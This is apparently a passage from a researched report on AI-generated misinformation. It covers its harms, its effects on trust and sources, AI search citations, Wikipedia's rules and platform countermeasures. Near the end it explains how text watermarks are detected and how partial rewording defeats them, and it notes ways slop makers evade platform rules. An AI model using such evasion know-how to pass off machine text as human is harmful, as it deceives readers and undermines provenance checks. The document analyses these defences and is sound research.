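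Network Rail's staff would have been right to stop the trains for an inspection even if they had thought the picture only 5% likely to be genuine. A fake costs almost nothing to make, and it can cause harm even when viewers doubt it, if they have to act on a small chance of disaster, as railway controllers and ambulance dispatchers do. The usual account of how viewing a fake leads to harm leaves out these cases because it assumes that sceptical viewers are safe.

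The riots in England in the summer of 2024 are a more serious case, but AI's role in them is much less clear. After a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, a false story spread that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, and a crowd attacked the town's mosque the next day. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* quotes a report that AI-generated misinformation, funded by online advertising, "played a role in injecting divisive falsehoods into the public discourse". This describes what was circulating but doesn't explain why people rioted. Ordinary users were also spreading the story on X, and inventing a name and religion for a suspect doesn't require AI. AI-written websites may have made the story look like news, which could have convinced some people who would have ignored a tweet, though it is hard to say how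 many.

During wars, fact-checkers regularly find false clips but rarely find their effects. In October 2026, people were sharing an AI-made video of a mushroom cloud as evidence of Ukrainian military losses, although it had been online since 2025, according to Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026). Others passed off AI footage and an old video of Dubai's airport as recent attacks on the airport in Riyadh. Unlike most viewers, people flying to Riyadh that week had a reason to act on those clips, but whether any did is unknown.

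### Which falsehoods could do harm

Full Fact and the University of Westminster have tried to sort AI-made falsehoods by the specific consequences they could have, using a model from an earlier four-year project at the university. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, faked audio, altered pictures and false statements by chatbots. People in Britain saw these items tens of millions of times in total.

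They judged that 94 of the 112 items gave people a substantially false understanding of something, rather than being wrong on a narrow point. Only 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, either alone or through repeated exposure to similar claims. The other 66, more than half of the AI-made falsehoods that fact-checkers had thought worth examining, had little or no such potential.

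The potential harms fall into eight fields:

- serious unrest and vigilante violence
- abuse bad enough to affect people's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams and hoaxes
- harm to individual or public health
- people's dealings with the police and the courts
- attitudes to climate policy
- belief in conspiracy theories that could lead to harm
- wider social and political attitudes

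The researchers also estimated how many people each potential outcome could affect. The 46 items had 58 potential outcomes between them. One concerned a specific individual, eight concerned individuals in general (as with scams and false remedies), ten concerned a particular community such as Jews, Muslims or trans people, and 39 concerned a large part of society. This last group makes up two-thirds of the outcomes, and its effects are the hardest to trace back to a video. The supplement adverts belong with the eight that concern individuals in general, and a researcher could at least look for people who bought the supplements.

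The classification concerns potential harm, so the 46 items may not all have caused harm. The 112 are also not a random sample, according to the report. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look popular or dangerous, so the share of potentially harmful items among all AI-made falsehoods is presumably lower than 41%. But the number of these falsehoods is growing, so the total harm can grow even if only a small share of them cause any. By October 2026, they made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026).

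### Whether more supply changes anything

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand for false stories is limited. Such stories were plentiful and easy to produce long before generative AI, yet most people saw few of them, because most people get their news from mainstream sources and don't pay much attention to news anyway. The heavy consumers were a small minority who sought out stories that suited what they already thought. They could already find as much as they wanted, so extra supply would mostly go unseen.

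Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better fakes would matter much, since a real photograph with a false caption can already mislead people. They didn't expect AI's ability to tailor messages to individuals to matter much either, because there was little evidence that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. Simon and Altay kept this general view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI had affected the 2024 elections far less than many people had predicted, partly because it is hard to persuade large numbers of people by any means.

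Some of the evidence since then supports them. AI music makes up far more of Deezer's uploads than of its streams, and people still write most of the articles at the top of Google's results. The point about captions has held up too, since misleading use of genuine information was still more common than outright fabrication in 2026, according to a Full Fact report described in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). More videos also don't give people more time to watch them. If AI-made falsehoods merely replace human-made ones in the feed, viewers are no worse off.

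Science Feedback's figures allow a rough test of whether they do. On TikTok, misinformation rose from about 20% of posts on the five topics in spring 2025 to 25% in October, when AI-made items were about 6% of posts. Without those items, the October figure would have been

(25 − 6) ÷ (100 − 6) = 20.2%,

which is almost exactly the spring level. The same calculation for YouTube gives 10.2%, compared with 8.5% in spring and 12.3% in October with the AI-made items included. On Facebook, X and Instagram, where AI-made misinformation was about 1% of posts or less, the total stayed broadly stable.

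This pattern suggests, weakly at best, that AI-made falsehoods were adding to human-made ones instead of replacing them. The fact-checkers did not count AI-made items in the spring, when there must have been some already, and the platforms may have changed their moderation in the meantime. With only two rounds on six platforms, the pattern could also be due to chance. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that demand was already satisfied.

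Feeds have probably weakened the argument more than increased supply has. It was strongest for websites, because people who didn't want false news could choose not to visit them. Feeds show people videos they never asked for. Deezer's low listening figure for AI tracks also supports the argument less than it seems to, because Deezer doesn't recommend those tracks.

The argument also fits some audiences better than others. The mostly over-65 viewers of the anti-Democrat channels with hired presenters resemble the committed minority that Simon, Altay and Mercier described, and such videos may only confirm what they already think. But thermometer leg is an invented condition, so people weren't already seeking videos about it. The women who watched them presumably wanted relief from real symptoms, and the tourists in Tasmania wanted a hot bath. Both groups wanted accurate information but found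 false information first. On subjects such as health and travel, where people start without a firm opinion, a larger supply of false content could well change what they believe.

### Small averages and a susceptible few

An effect that is tiny on average can still be large for some people. If a video shifts the beliefs of 1,000 viewers by an average of 0.1 points on a 10-point scale, every viewer may have moved by 0.1 points, or 20 may have changed their minds, moving five points each, while the other 980 didn't move at all.

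Ordinary experiments can't tell these two cases apart. If one viewer in 50 were susceptible, the 212 people Guo and colleagues tested would include about four of them. The difference in belief in false headlines between the study's two groups had a standard error of 0.13 points, so the team would probably have missed an average shift of 0.1. A finding of "no significant effect" on belief is therefore compatible with serious harm to one viewer in 50.

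People differ in how strongly repetition affects them. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 113 and 430 participants, who made 108,600 judgements of truth in total. Each experiment had five sessions over 33 days. The differences between people were substantial, and those strongly affected in one session tended to be strongly affected in later ones. *Illusory implications* infers from the wider research that nobody can live among false claims without being affected by them. Both can be true if everyone is affected at least a little and some people much more.

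Recommendation software could make these differences larger. In the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, a single topic soon filled nearly half the feed of accounts that watched only that topic. If people who believe health videos also watch them for longer, the most susceptible viewers will see the most repetitions. The first few repetitions of a claim add the most to belief, so a heavy viewer's belief in any one claim should level off, but the number of different false claims they have seen will keep growing.

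Simon, Altay and Mercier could reply that such people would have found false remedies anyway, as people did long before AI, and some surely would have. But this kind of harm can happen even when few people are influenced. A few hundred people in one town are enough for a riot, and an advert with nine buyers per 1,000 views is a success for its maker. In a survey of 1,000 viewers, the average effect on behaviour would look close to zero because the other 991 didn't buy anything.

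## What it does to trust and to the sources people rely on

People who believe nothing they see in a feed can still be misled. They may dismiss a genuine video as AI-made, or check a claim against another source that repeats the same mistake.

### The cost of constant doubt

People normally accept what they see and hear unless something makes them suspicious. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, calls this the truth default, and it works well because most information is accurate enough. Cuihua Shen, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, says in an August 2026 UC Davis article that "seeing is believing" used to save people the effort of questioning every image, and that they lose this benefit when scepticism becomes the default. She compares online media to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everyone. Platforms may earn money from the engagement that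 false content attracts, while users spend time and attention checking it.

Doubt also leads people to reject real clips. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 clips someone watches are AI-made, and the viewer judges each clip correctly 62.5% of the time, the average in the video test by Xue and colleagues. The viewer will catch about 31 of the fakes but reject about 356 of the 950 real clips. Including the 19 missed fakes, that makes 375 mistakes, compared with 50 for someone who took every clip as real. At this level of skill, doubt reduces mistakes only once more than 37.5% of the clips are AI-made.

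Wrongly trusting one fake doctor can do more harm than dismissing a hundred real dog videos as fake. Checking each clip would work better than guessing, but at 30 seconds a clip, 1,000 clips would take more than eight hours.

News organisations also lose out when people wrongly doubt authentic material. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI-generated image. On average, the image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. Labelling the AI images did little to correct these beliefs. The researchers randomised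 the images but not the beliefs, so some of the gap may come from people who already disliked the outlet and therefore assumed its image was AI-generated.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist and doubt what they see, someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

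Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, measured the advantage politicians gain by calling real scandals false, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another accused opponents of a smear. In four of the experiments, the comparison group read no response from the politician.

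When participants had read about the scandal in text, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose slightly even among supporters of the other party. When participants had watched the scandal on video, the false denials had no significant effect in three of four tests. The exception was the November 2022 test of the version that blamed opponents.

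It is less clear that AI has much to do with this. One of the experiments compared calling a story misinformation with plainly denying it and with apologizing. The misinformation claim earned more support than the apology, but its lead over the plain denial was small and not statistically significant. The dividend may be mostly the benefit politicians have always gained from denying things. The false claims did not lower trust in the media, except in comparison with an apology, which confirms that the story was right.

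A newer experiment found that politicians can also benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. After the deepfake claim, they rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

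The gap of about 1.2 points probably overstates the dividend. Apologising for being drunk at work means admitting it, and no group saw the video without a response, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. The researchers attributed only 0.2 of the 1.2 points to people believing the video was fake. The sample was small and mostly students. Still, the data come from early 2024, more than a year after Schiff and colleagues last tested video. Generators have improved greatly since then, and whatever protection video evidence offered in 2021 has probably weakened.

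A case from Sudan's civil war shows how a false denial can fail. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced an authentic leaked recording in which Ardol and two others made damaging remarks about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, sorted 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91% distrusted it and 2% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate inside jokes or overlapping voices, an argument that is weaker now than it was in 2023.

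Mohamed also looked at replies to a real deepfake, an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024. About 82% of the replies expressed distrust of the post, but only a tenth of the reasons given involved AI. The most common was distrust of the presenter. Some people accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general seemed to say. Commenters mostly reached the right answer on both recordings, but largely by asking whose side the speaker was on, a method that would fail against a fake from their own side. The most-liked replies to two posts can't be taken as representative of Sudanese opinion, and a comment doesn't always reveal what its writer believes.

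Denying that a recording is real can help the accused even when nobody believes the denial. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander in an international court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the voice. The judges may reject the claim, but by then it may have delayed the trial and forced both sides to hire experts. This is legal reasoning about what could happen and doesn't show how often it does.

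People can also cast doubt on real footage without lying. On 21 October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images were showing events that had never happened there. Such fakes did exist, but so did plenty of real footage of violence. Macron did not identify the images, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Associated Press reporting. When a warning doesn't identify the fakes, viewers can apply it to any footage they would rather not believe.

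### Doubt that sends readers to a newspaper

Doubt can also help sources that deserve trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily. In February and March 2025 the newspaper invited subscribers and a few website visitors to take a picture quiz. Half of the 17,199 people who took it, chosen at random, had to pick the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs, while the others had to say which countries the pictures came from. The AI group got only 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% for the geography group, so most people in the AI group learned that they could not tell which pictures were AI-generated.

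The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in every news source the survey asked about, including the newspaper itself. The falls were small, but they differed greatly as a share of the geography group's trust, which the last column of the table shows. The table uses figures that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026.

| Source | Trust in the geography group (0 to 3) | Fall after the AI quiz | Fall as a share of trust |
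|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 12% |

This fits the theory behind the experiment. Readers want accurate reports, and AI fakes make every source less reliable, but an outlet with good editors can filter out some of them. Its reports become a little less trustworthy but more valuable relative to other sources.

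Among the roughly 6,000 people whose visits the researchers could track, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days and about 1.5% more often over two weeks. Five months later, the share who still had a subscription was 1.2 percentage points higher, which the researchers describe as a cut of about a third in cancellations. With some 3,000 tracked readers in each group, that is roughly 36 people. The researchers estimate the extra subscription revenue at €456,000 a year.

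The result may not extend far beyond such readers. About 94% of the people who took the quiz already subscribed to the newspaper, and they gave it almost the highest possible score for trust. The increase in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. People who have no outlet they trust may react to the same doubt by giving up on news, and this experiment could not detect that. A single quiz is also much milder than months of slop. A survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern about misinformation. By October 2025 the team had registered a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 subscribers and an article on how to spot deepfake videos.

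### How an error can come to confirm itself

Readers who want to check a claim usually look for a second source, which helps only if that source did not copy the first. Suppose someone with no prior opinion finds a claim on a website that is right nine times out of ten. The odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1. If two equally reliable sites reach the same conclusion independently, the odds rise to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If those two sites copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1, although the reader sees the same three pages in both cases.

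AI could create false agreement among sources. A model makes up a claim and a website publishes it. Other sites copy or paraphrase the article, a chatbot or search summary repeats the claim, and somebody then cites the chatbot or the copies as confirmation.

In the clearest documented case, a team led by Osmanovic Thunström, an AI strategist at a Swedish research organisation, invented a disease called bixonimania as a test. According to Smithsonian magazine, in early 2024 the team published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that other scientists have not yet reviewed. Chatbots began to describe the disease as real. Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the fake preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light, according to *‘Bixonimania’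 Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses.

This case shows that invented pages can reach chatbots and that invented papers can reach a journal. It is unclear whether chatbots led the Indian researchers to the preprints, which they could have found with an ordinary search. The loop also began with people deliberately planting a falsehood rather than with a model's mistake.

There is separate evidence for other parts of the loop. A business published an article about hot springs in Tasmania that do not exist, an error made by AI, and the French sites that Jean-Marc Manach tracks paraphrase other outlets in bulk. In Sudan, according to Mohamed, someone made an AI recording of a paramilitary leader plotting with politicians, as satire or to raise awareness, and said that it was AI-generated. People shared it as authentic in March 2024, and national television broadcast it. But no published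 case seems to follow one accidental AI error from the first page to a citation that appears to confirm it. Tracing one would be hard because paraphrasing removes the shared wording that would connect the copies. Any estimate of how often the full loop happens is therefore conjecture, as is the idea that later AI models will learn the errors from the copies.

### What AI search tools cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search tools cite AI-written pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, and 27.8% of those that Copilot cited. The overall figure is close to Graphite's 18% for articles that chatbots cite and no higher than most estimates of AI's share of the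 web, so on this evidence the tools do not particularly favour AI text.

Google may be an exception on sensitive subjects. In a 2026 study summarised by *User First Intelligence* (2026), Kakimov and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones on questions about subjects such as health and money. This was true even after the researchers allowed for how highly each document ranked.

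Two other studies come closer to measuring errors. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims, mostly because they left out the information. An unsupported claim can still be true, but readers cannot confirm it from the cited pages.

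Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found in *Does the Citation Matter?* that, for health questions, the summaries replaced many of the sources that ordinary search ranks highest. Summaries appeared for 96.4% of the questions but cited only 44.4% of the top five search results. They drew more on commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as Britain's National Health Service. The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility. How well the citations supported a summary's statements was unrelated to the summary's accuracy, so readers can't treat good citations as a sign of an accurate answer.

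Few readers would find out if an AI summary cited a source that didn't support it. According to *User First Intelligence*, people clicked on a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that showed one.

Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) more often than sites that publish misinformation do. Blocking protects a newspaper's work from copying, but it may also leave AI tools with fewer reliable sources to draw on.

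### Wikipedia's rules

An error on Wikipedia would spread further than one on almost any other site. *User First Intelligence* describes a 2026 study in which five AI search systems were given 11,000 real questions and cited Wikipedia more than any other domain. Developers also use its articles to train language models. Volunteers write and check the articles, and the site depends on references that readers can look up, so invented references are especially damaging.

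In October 2024, Princeton researchers estimated that AI had helped write about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from that August. Some were on harmless subjects, while others promoted businesses or political interests. Volunteers who review drafts complained about the volume, and one described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Generating such a draft takes a minute, but an editor can need far longer to show that its references don't exist, so the volunteers bear much the same burden that Shen describes for social media users.

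In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. The typical evidence is text that a careful person would have removed, such as a chatbot's phrase "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or references that are invented or unrelated to the subject. In March 2026, the site prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite article text, except to correct their own writing or translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages.

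Software now supports the rules. A filter introduced in December 2025 detects edits that may contain AI-generated text. In September 2026, another filter began looking for references that may come from AI tools, and the editing page began warning people who paste text with hidden traces of a chatbot.

These measures work best against careless contributors. Someone who deletes the chatbot's phrases and supplies real references that don't quite support the text will be harder to catch. The exception for translation can also let errors from other languages' Wikipedias into the English one. The ban covers only the English site. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer project to clean up AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" in 2025, before the broader ban. There seems to be no published count of AI errors that remain on Wikipedia, so how well the rules work is unknown.

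### Crowding out careful work

Slop could make careful producers' work harder to find or take away the money that pays for it. The evidence for lost money is stronger.

AI-generated videos about Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where 918 people died in November 1978, have multiplied quickly. Cole Waterman, a crime reporter who studies the settlement, had counted at least 143 of them on YouTube Shorts by 31 May 2026, nearly all less than six weeks old. San Diego State University's *Jonestown Tragedy Deluged in AI Slop* describes videos in which guards hunt down and execute people fleeing into the jungle, which did not happen, and in which the settlement's white leader, Jim Jones, appears as a member of various races. About four new videos a day were still appearing after Waterman finished the article.

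Most of the 143 videos had views in the single or low double digits, and a few reached the hundreds. If they averaged 50 views, the total would be about 7,000, so they can't have taken much of an audience away from historians. They could still clutter search results for a student who doesn't know which channels to trust. Watching them also took one careful observer several weeks.

Waterman had earlier suffered a more direct loss. In November 2023 the news site MLive published a series of Waterman's articles about a family who died at Jonestown. Almost as soon as each one appeared, a website based in Europe published an AI-altered version under another journalist's name, with AI-generated pictures of a charred settlement. The copies cost almost nothing to make but could compete for readers with the originals, which had taken research. The site has since closed, and nobody knows how many readers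 it took.

Search summaries affect publishers' income on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues report that Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion users, and that well over half of the pages they cite carry display advertising. A publisher earns nothing from those adverts if the reader doesn't click through from the summary, while Google can still show its own adverts on the results page. The study did not measure publishers' losses. Wikipedia carries no advertising but relies on visitors to become donors and editors. Its visits fell by 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, blames on generative AI and social media.

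The experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that subscription newspapers have some protection. Heavy readers who trust other sources less may keep a paper they already pay for. A free site that relies on visitors from search engines does not get this benefit, even if it is just as careful.

Checking also costs more than it used to. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that journalists who reconstruct events from videos and satellite images say AI manipulation, shrinking access to footage and rising costs have made their work harder. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, has less time for other claims, such as a minister's misleading statistics, unless its budget has grown along with the number of AI-made falsehoods it checks.

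## What slows it down

Platforms can refuse to pay for slop, remove it or label it. Viewers can filter some of it out or learn to doubt it, and governments can pass laws about it. Most of these measures depend on how someone made or posted a video, and very few on whether it is true.

### Refusing to pay

YouTube has long refused to pay for repetitive videos. On 15 July 2025 it renamed the rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos. Its examples included slideshows with hardly any commentary, channels that only read out text from websites, and AI videos that follow a generic template and add nothing of the maker's own. YouTube could stop paying a whole channel because of a few such videos.

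A channel passed review if the average viewer could clearly tell that its content differed from video to video. The test made sense when variety took effort, but a language model can now change the names, wording and pictures in fifty versions of one story for almost nothing. Reviewers also see only part of each channel, mainly its newest and most-viewed videos and its titles and thumbnails.

In July 2026 YouTube clarified the rule by replacing the heading with three narrower ones. The first still covers generic or repetitive content. The second covers "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as endless animals in peril or realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing a celebrity has died. The third covers AI personas that pose as experts in subjects such as health, law, finance or politics, and YouTube's example is an AI "doctor" offering wellness remedies. This would bar "Dr.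 Isabela Navarro" from earning advertising money even if the claim that honey raises testosterone were true.

YouTube's payment rules come closer to policing falsehood than most of its other rules. The payment rules for children's videos, for example, penalize a video that promises to teach numbers and gets them wrong. But the payment rules only determine who gets paid, as Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, stressed in an interview reported in Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. A channel suspended from payment has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90. In the meantime, its videos can stay up and YouTube can keep recommending them.

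The best available test of the "inauthentic content" rule's effect is rough. In Science Feedback's check, 81% of unreliable YouTube channels seemed to be earning money, which was consistent with its result from the spring of 2025, before the rule. Few of those channels may have been publishing slop, so the rule could have hurt mass producers without changing this figure. The figure does suggest that YouTube's payment rules as a whole do little to keep money from channels that spread falsehoods.

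Video makers who lose YouTube's payments can still earn money elsewhere, such as from commissions on supplements. They can also spread their videos over several channels so that no single one looks repetitive. YouTube forbids people to open new channels to escape a suspension and may close all of their channels if they do, but it first has to work out that the channels belong to the same person. Propagandists paid by a sponsor don't depend on YouTube's payments.

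### Removing channels

In January 2026 Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels were gone. Together they had 4.72 billion views, 35 million subscribers and an estimated income of $9.8 million a year, though the income estimate uses the midpoints of very wide ranges from the statistics site Social Blade. Net Influencer reports that 11 had disappeared completely and the other five still existed but had no videos, so some owners may have emptied their own channels.

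YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised on 21 January to tackle low-quality AI content (Bloomberg, *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026*, 2026), so the removal of channels that post it looks like a change of policy. The number removed had reached at least 18 by the end of the month, but the trade site Tubefilter (2026) noted that the genre was still common on YouTube. A channel with a billion views has also had most of its effect by the time YouTube removes it.

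The delay matters more when the videos are about the news. Canada held a federal election on 28 April 2025. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* identified 42 YouTube channels that posed as Canadian news sources and posted AI-generated videos, many of them about recounts in close races. Of 771 videos about Canada, 23 cast doubt on the vote. Seventeen raised suspicions about ballots in Vancouver South, and others described a suspicious surge in the Liberals' advance votes. A model probably invented both stories, since no district was still called Vancouver South and Elections Canada doesn't publish advance votes by party.

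YouTube suspended most of the 42 channels while DFRLab was still investigating. Many had been active in mid-June, more than six weeks after the election and after the recounts had finished. By the time YouTube suspended the channels, the videos had more than five million views, and people had shared them in Facebook groups. Three of the channels had posted slightly reworded versions of one script under the same title within a few days, and the most popular copy had 220,000 views.

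The American network with hired presenters lasted longer. Within about a day of Semafor's investigation in September 2026, YouTube closed 20 channels, including all 13 that Semafor had named. YouTube gave spam as the reason, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* points out that spam concerns volume and authenticity, so YouTube never ruled on whether the videos were accurate. Dozens of TikTok accounts kept posting clips from the channels.

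Platforms often act only after a journalist writes to them. YouTube removed several other channels after an earlier Semafor story in August, and Indicator reports that TikTok took down close to 200 accounts in October 2025 and hundreds of hoax videos in April 2026 after hearing from its reporters. These cases may make the platforms look slower than they are, because journalists rarely cover channels that software removes quickly.

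*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a Google system that looks for groups of related accounts before it judges their videos. One part groups channels that seem to share an owner or a script, using Google's private data on how accounts behave. Another part summarises each channel's videos, wording and upload rhythm, and a language model uses the summary to decide whether the channel is slop. The system decides clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Rewording a script doesn't help the maker much, because the system compares the meaning of scripts and the habits of channels.

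In tests on AI-narrated stories, the software caught 83% of the channels in violation, and 95% of the channels it flagged were violations. For sexual slop, it caught 68%. Its approvals were least reliable in a category of shock and gore labelled "child safety", where 28% of the videos it approved were violations.

About 5% of the system's automatic verdicts were wrong in tests, but less than 1% of its decisions were later overturned. Either the group requirement removes most of the mistakes, or many owners of wrongly closed channels never win an appeal. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) write in an abstract that the system is deployed at a major video platform. According to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, it closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups within six months. Mathur and colleagues give no such total, so the figure is uncertain. If it is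 right, the average group had fewer than three channels.

### Why platforms police behaviour

Fact-checking every YouTube video by hand is impractical. People upload more than 20 million a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). At ten minutes each, checking them would take over 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and checking one in a thousand would still take more than 400. YouTube already has records of upload times, shared devices and repeated templates, which software can compare in seconds.

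Enforcing rules on behaviour is also less controversial than judging content, because a platform that closes a channel for spam doesn't have to defend a view on a political subject such as the mayor of New York. YouTube has narrowed its rules on political falsehoods. Since 31 January 2025, it has removed false claims of widespread election fraud only when they concern three past presidential elections in Brazil, according to its log of policy changes. The Canadian videos about missing ballots therefore broke no specific rule on election falsehoods.

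In the same log, YouTube said it would take tougher action against titles and thumbnails that promise something the video doesn't deliver, especially on breaking news and politics. The video about Hilton hotels fits that description almost exactly, and a reviewer could have confirmed this by watching it. But YouTube gave spam as its reason for closing the network, perhaps because that was the quickest way to remove 20 channels at once.

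Policing behaviour is slow because a pattern needs time to form. One channel with three videos looks like any beginner. The network becomes visible only after dozens of uploads, and meanwhile each video is collecting most of its views. Suppose a news video gets half of its eventual views in the first three days, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. Removing it after t days then prevents a share of

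2^(−t ÷ 3)

of its views, which is 79% after one day, 20% after a week and 4% after two weeks. The three-day figure is a guess, and a how-to video that people find through search would lose views far more slowly. But removing a story about a recount six weeks later can hardly matter to its audience. Its main value is that the channel can't post the next one.

### Three ways to tell that something is AI-made

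Labeling an item as AI-generated requires a person or system to identify it as made by AI. Detection, watermarks and provenance data fail in different ways, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

Detection software examines a finished file and estimates how likely it is that AI made it. It needs no help from the file's maker or the AI company, but its estimates are never certain, and it has to be updated as generators improve.

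Provenance data is attached to a file and records how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from an industry group called C2PA, and platforms often display the data under the name Content Credentials. A digital signature reveals tampering with the record, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and many platforms strip it during upload. The AI Incident Database describes a 2025 Washington Post test in which none of the platforms tested kept the data on an AI video or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that users had to click to see.

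A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels. It survives copying better, but usually only the company that made it can read it. In text, one common design works through word choice. At each step a secret key marks half of the possible next tokens as favoured, and the model leans slightly towards those. A person who doesn't know the key will pick favoured tokens about half of the time. If 130 out of 200 tokens in an article are favoured, the excess in standard deviations is

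(130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.2,

which chance would produce in fewer than 1 human article in 50,000. If another model rewrites half of the article, the expected count drops to about 115 and the excess to 2.1. Roughly 1 human article in 50 would score that high, so the watermark no longer proves anything. The AI company Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its model Claude, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

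Watermarks and provenance data depend on the tool's maker to add them. Mathur and colleagues note that people who mean harm often use open models without these safeguards, or strip out the data. None of the three methods would have flagged the hired presenters.

### How often labels appear

In October 2025 Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

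A second audit in March 2026 found that every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of the problem was that Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site. Labelling worked well when both the AI tool and the platform supported it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

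These were easy cases, because a reporter used mainstream tools and did not try to hide it. Science Feedback found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation it examined, all of which was already circulating. This is lower than Indicator's 33%, probably in part because some makers remove the marks or choose tools that leave none. The samples also cover different platforms.

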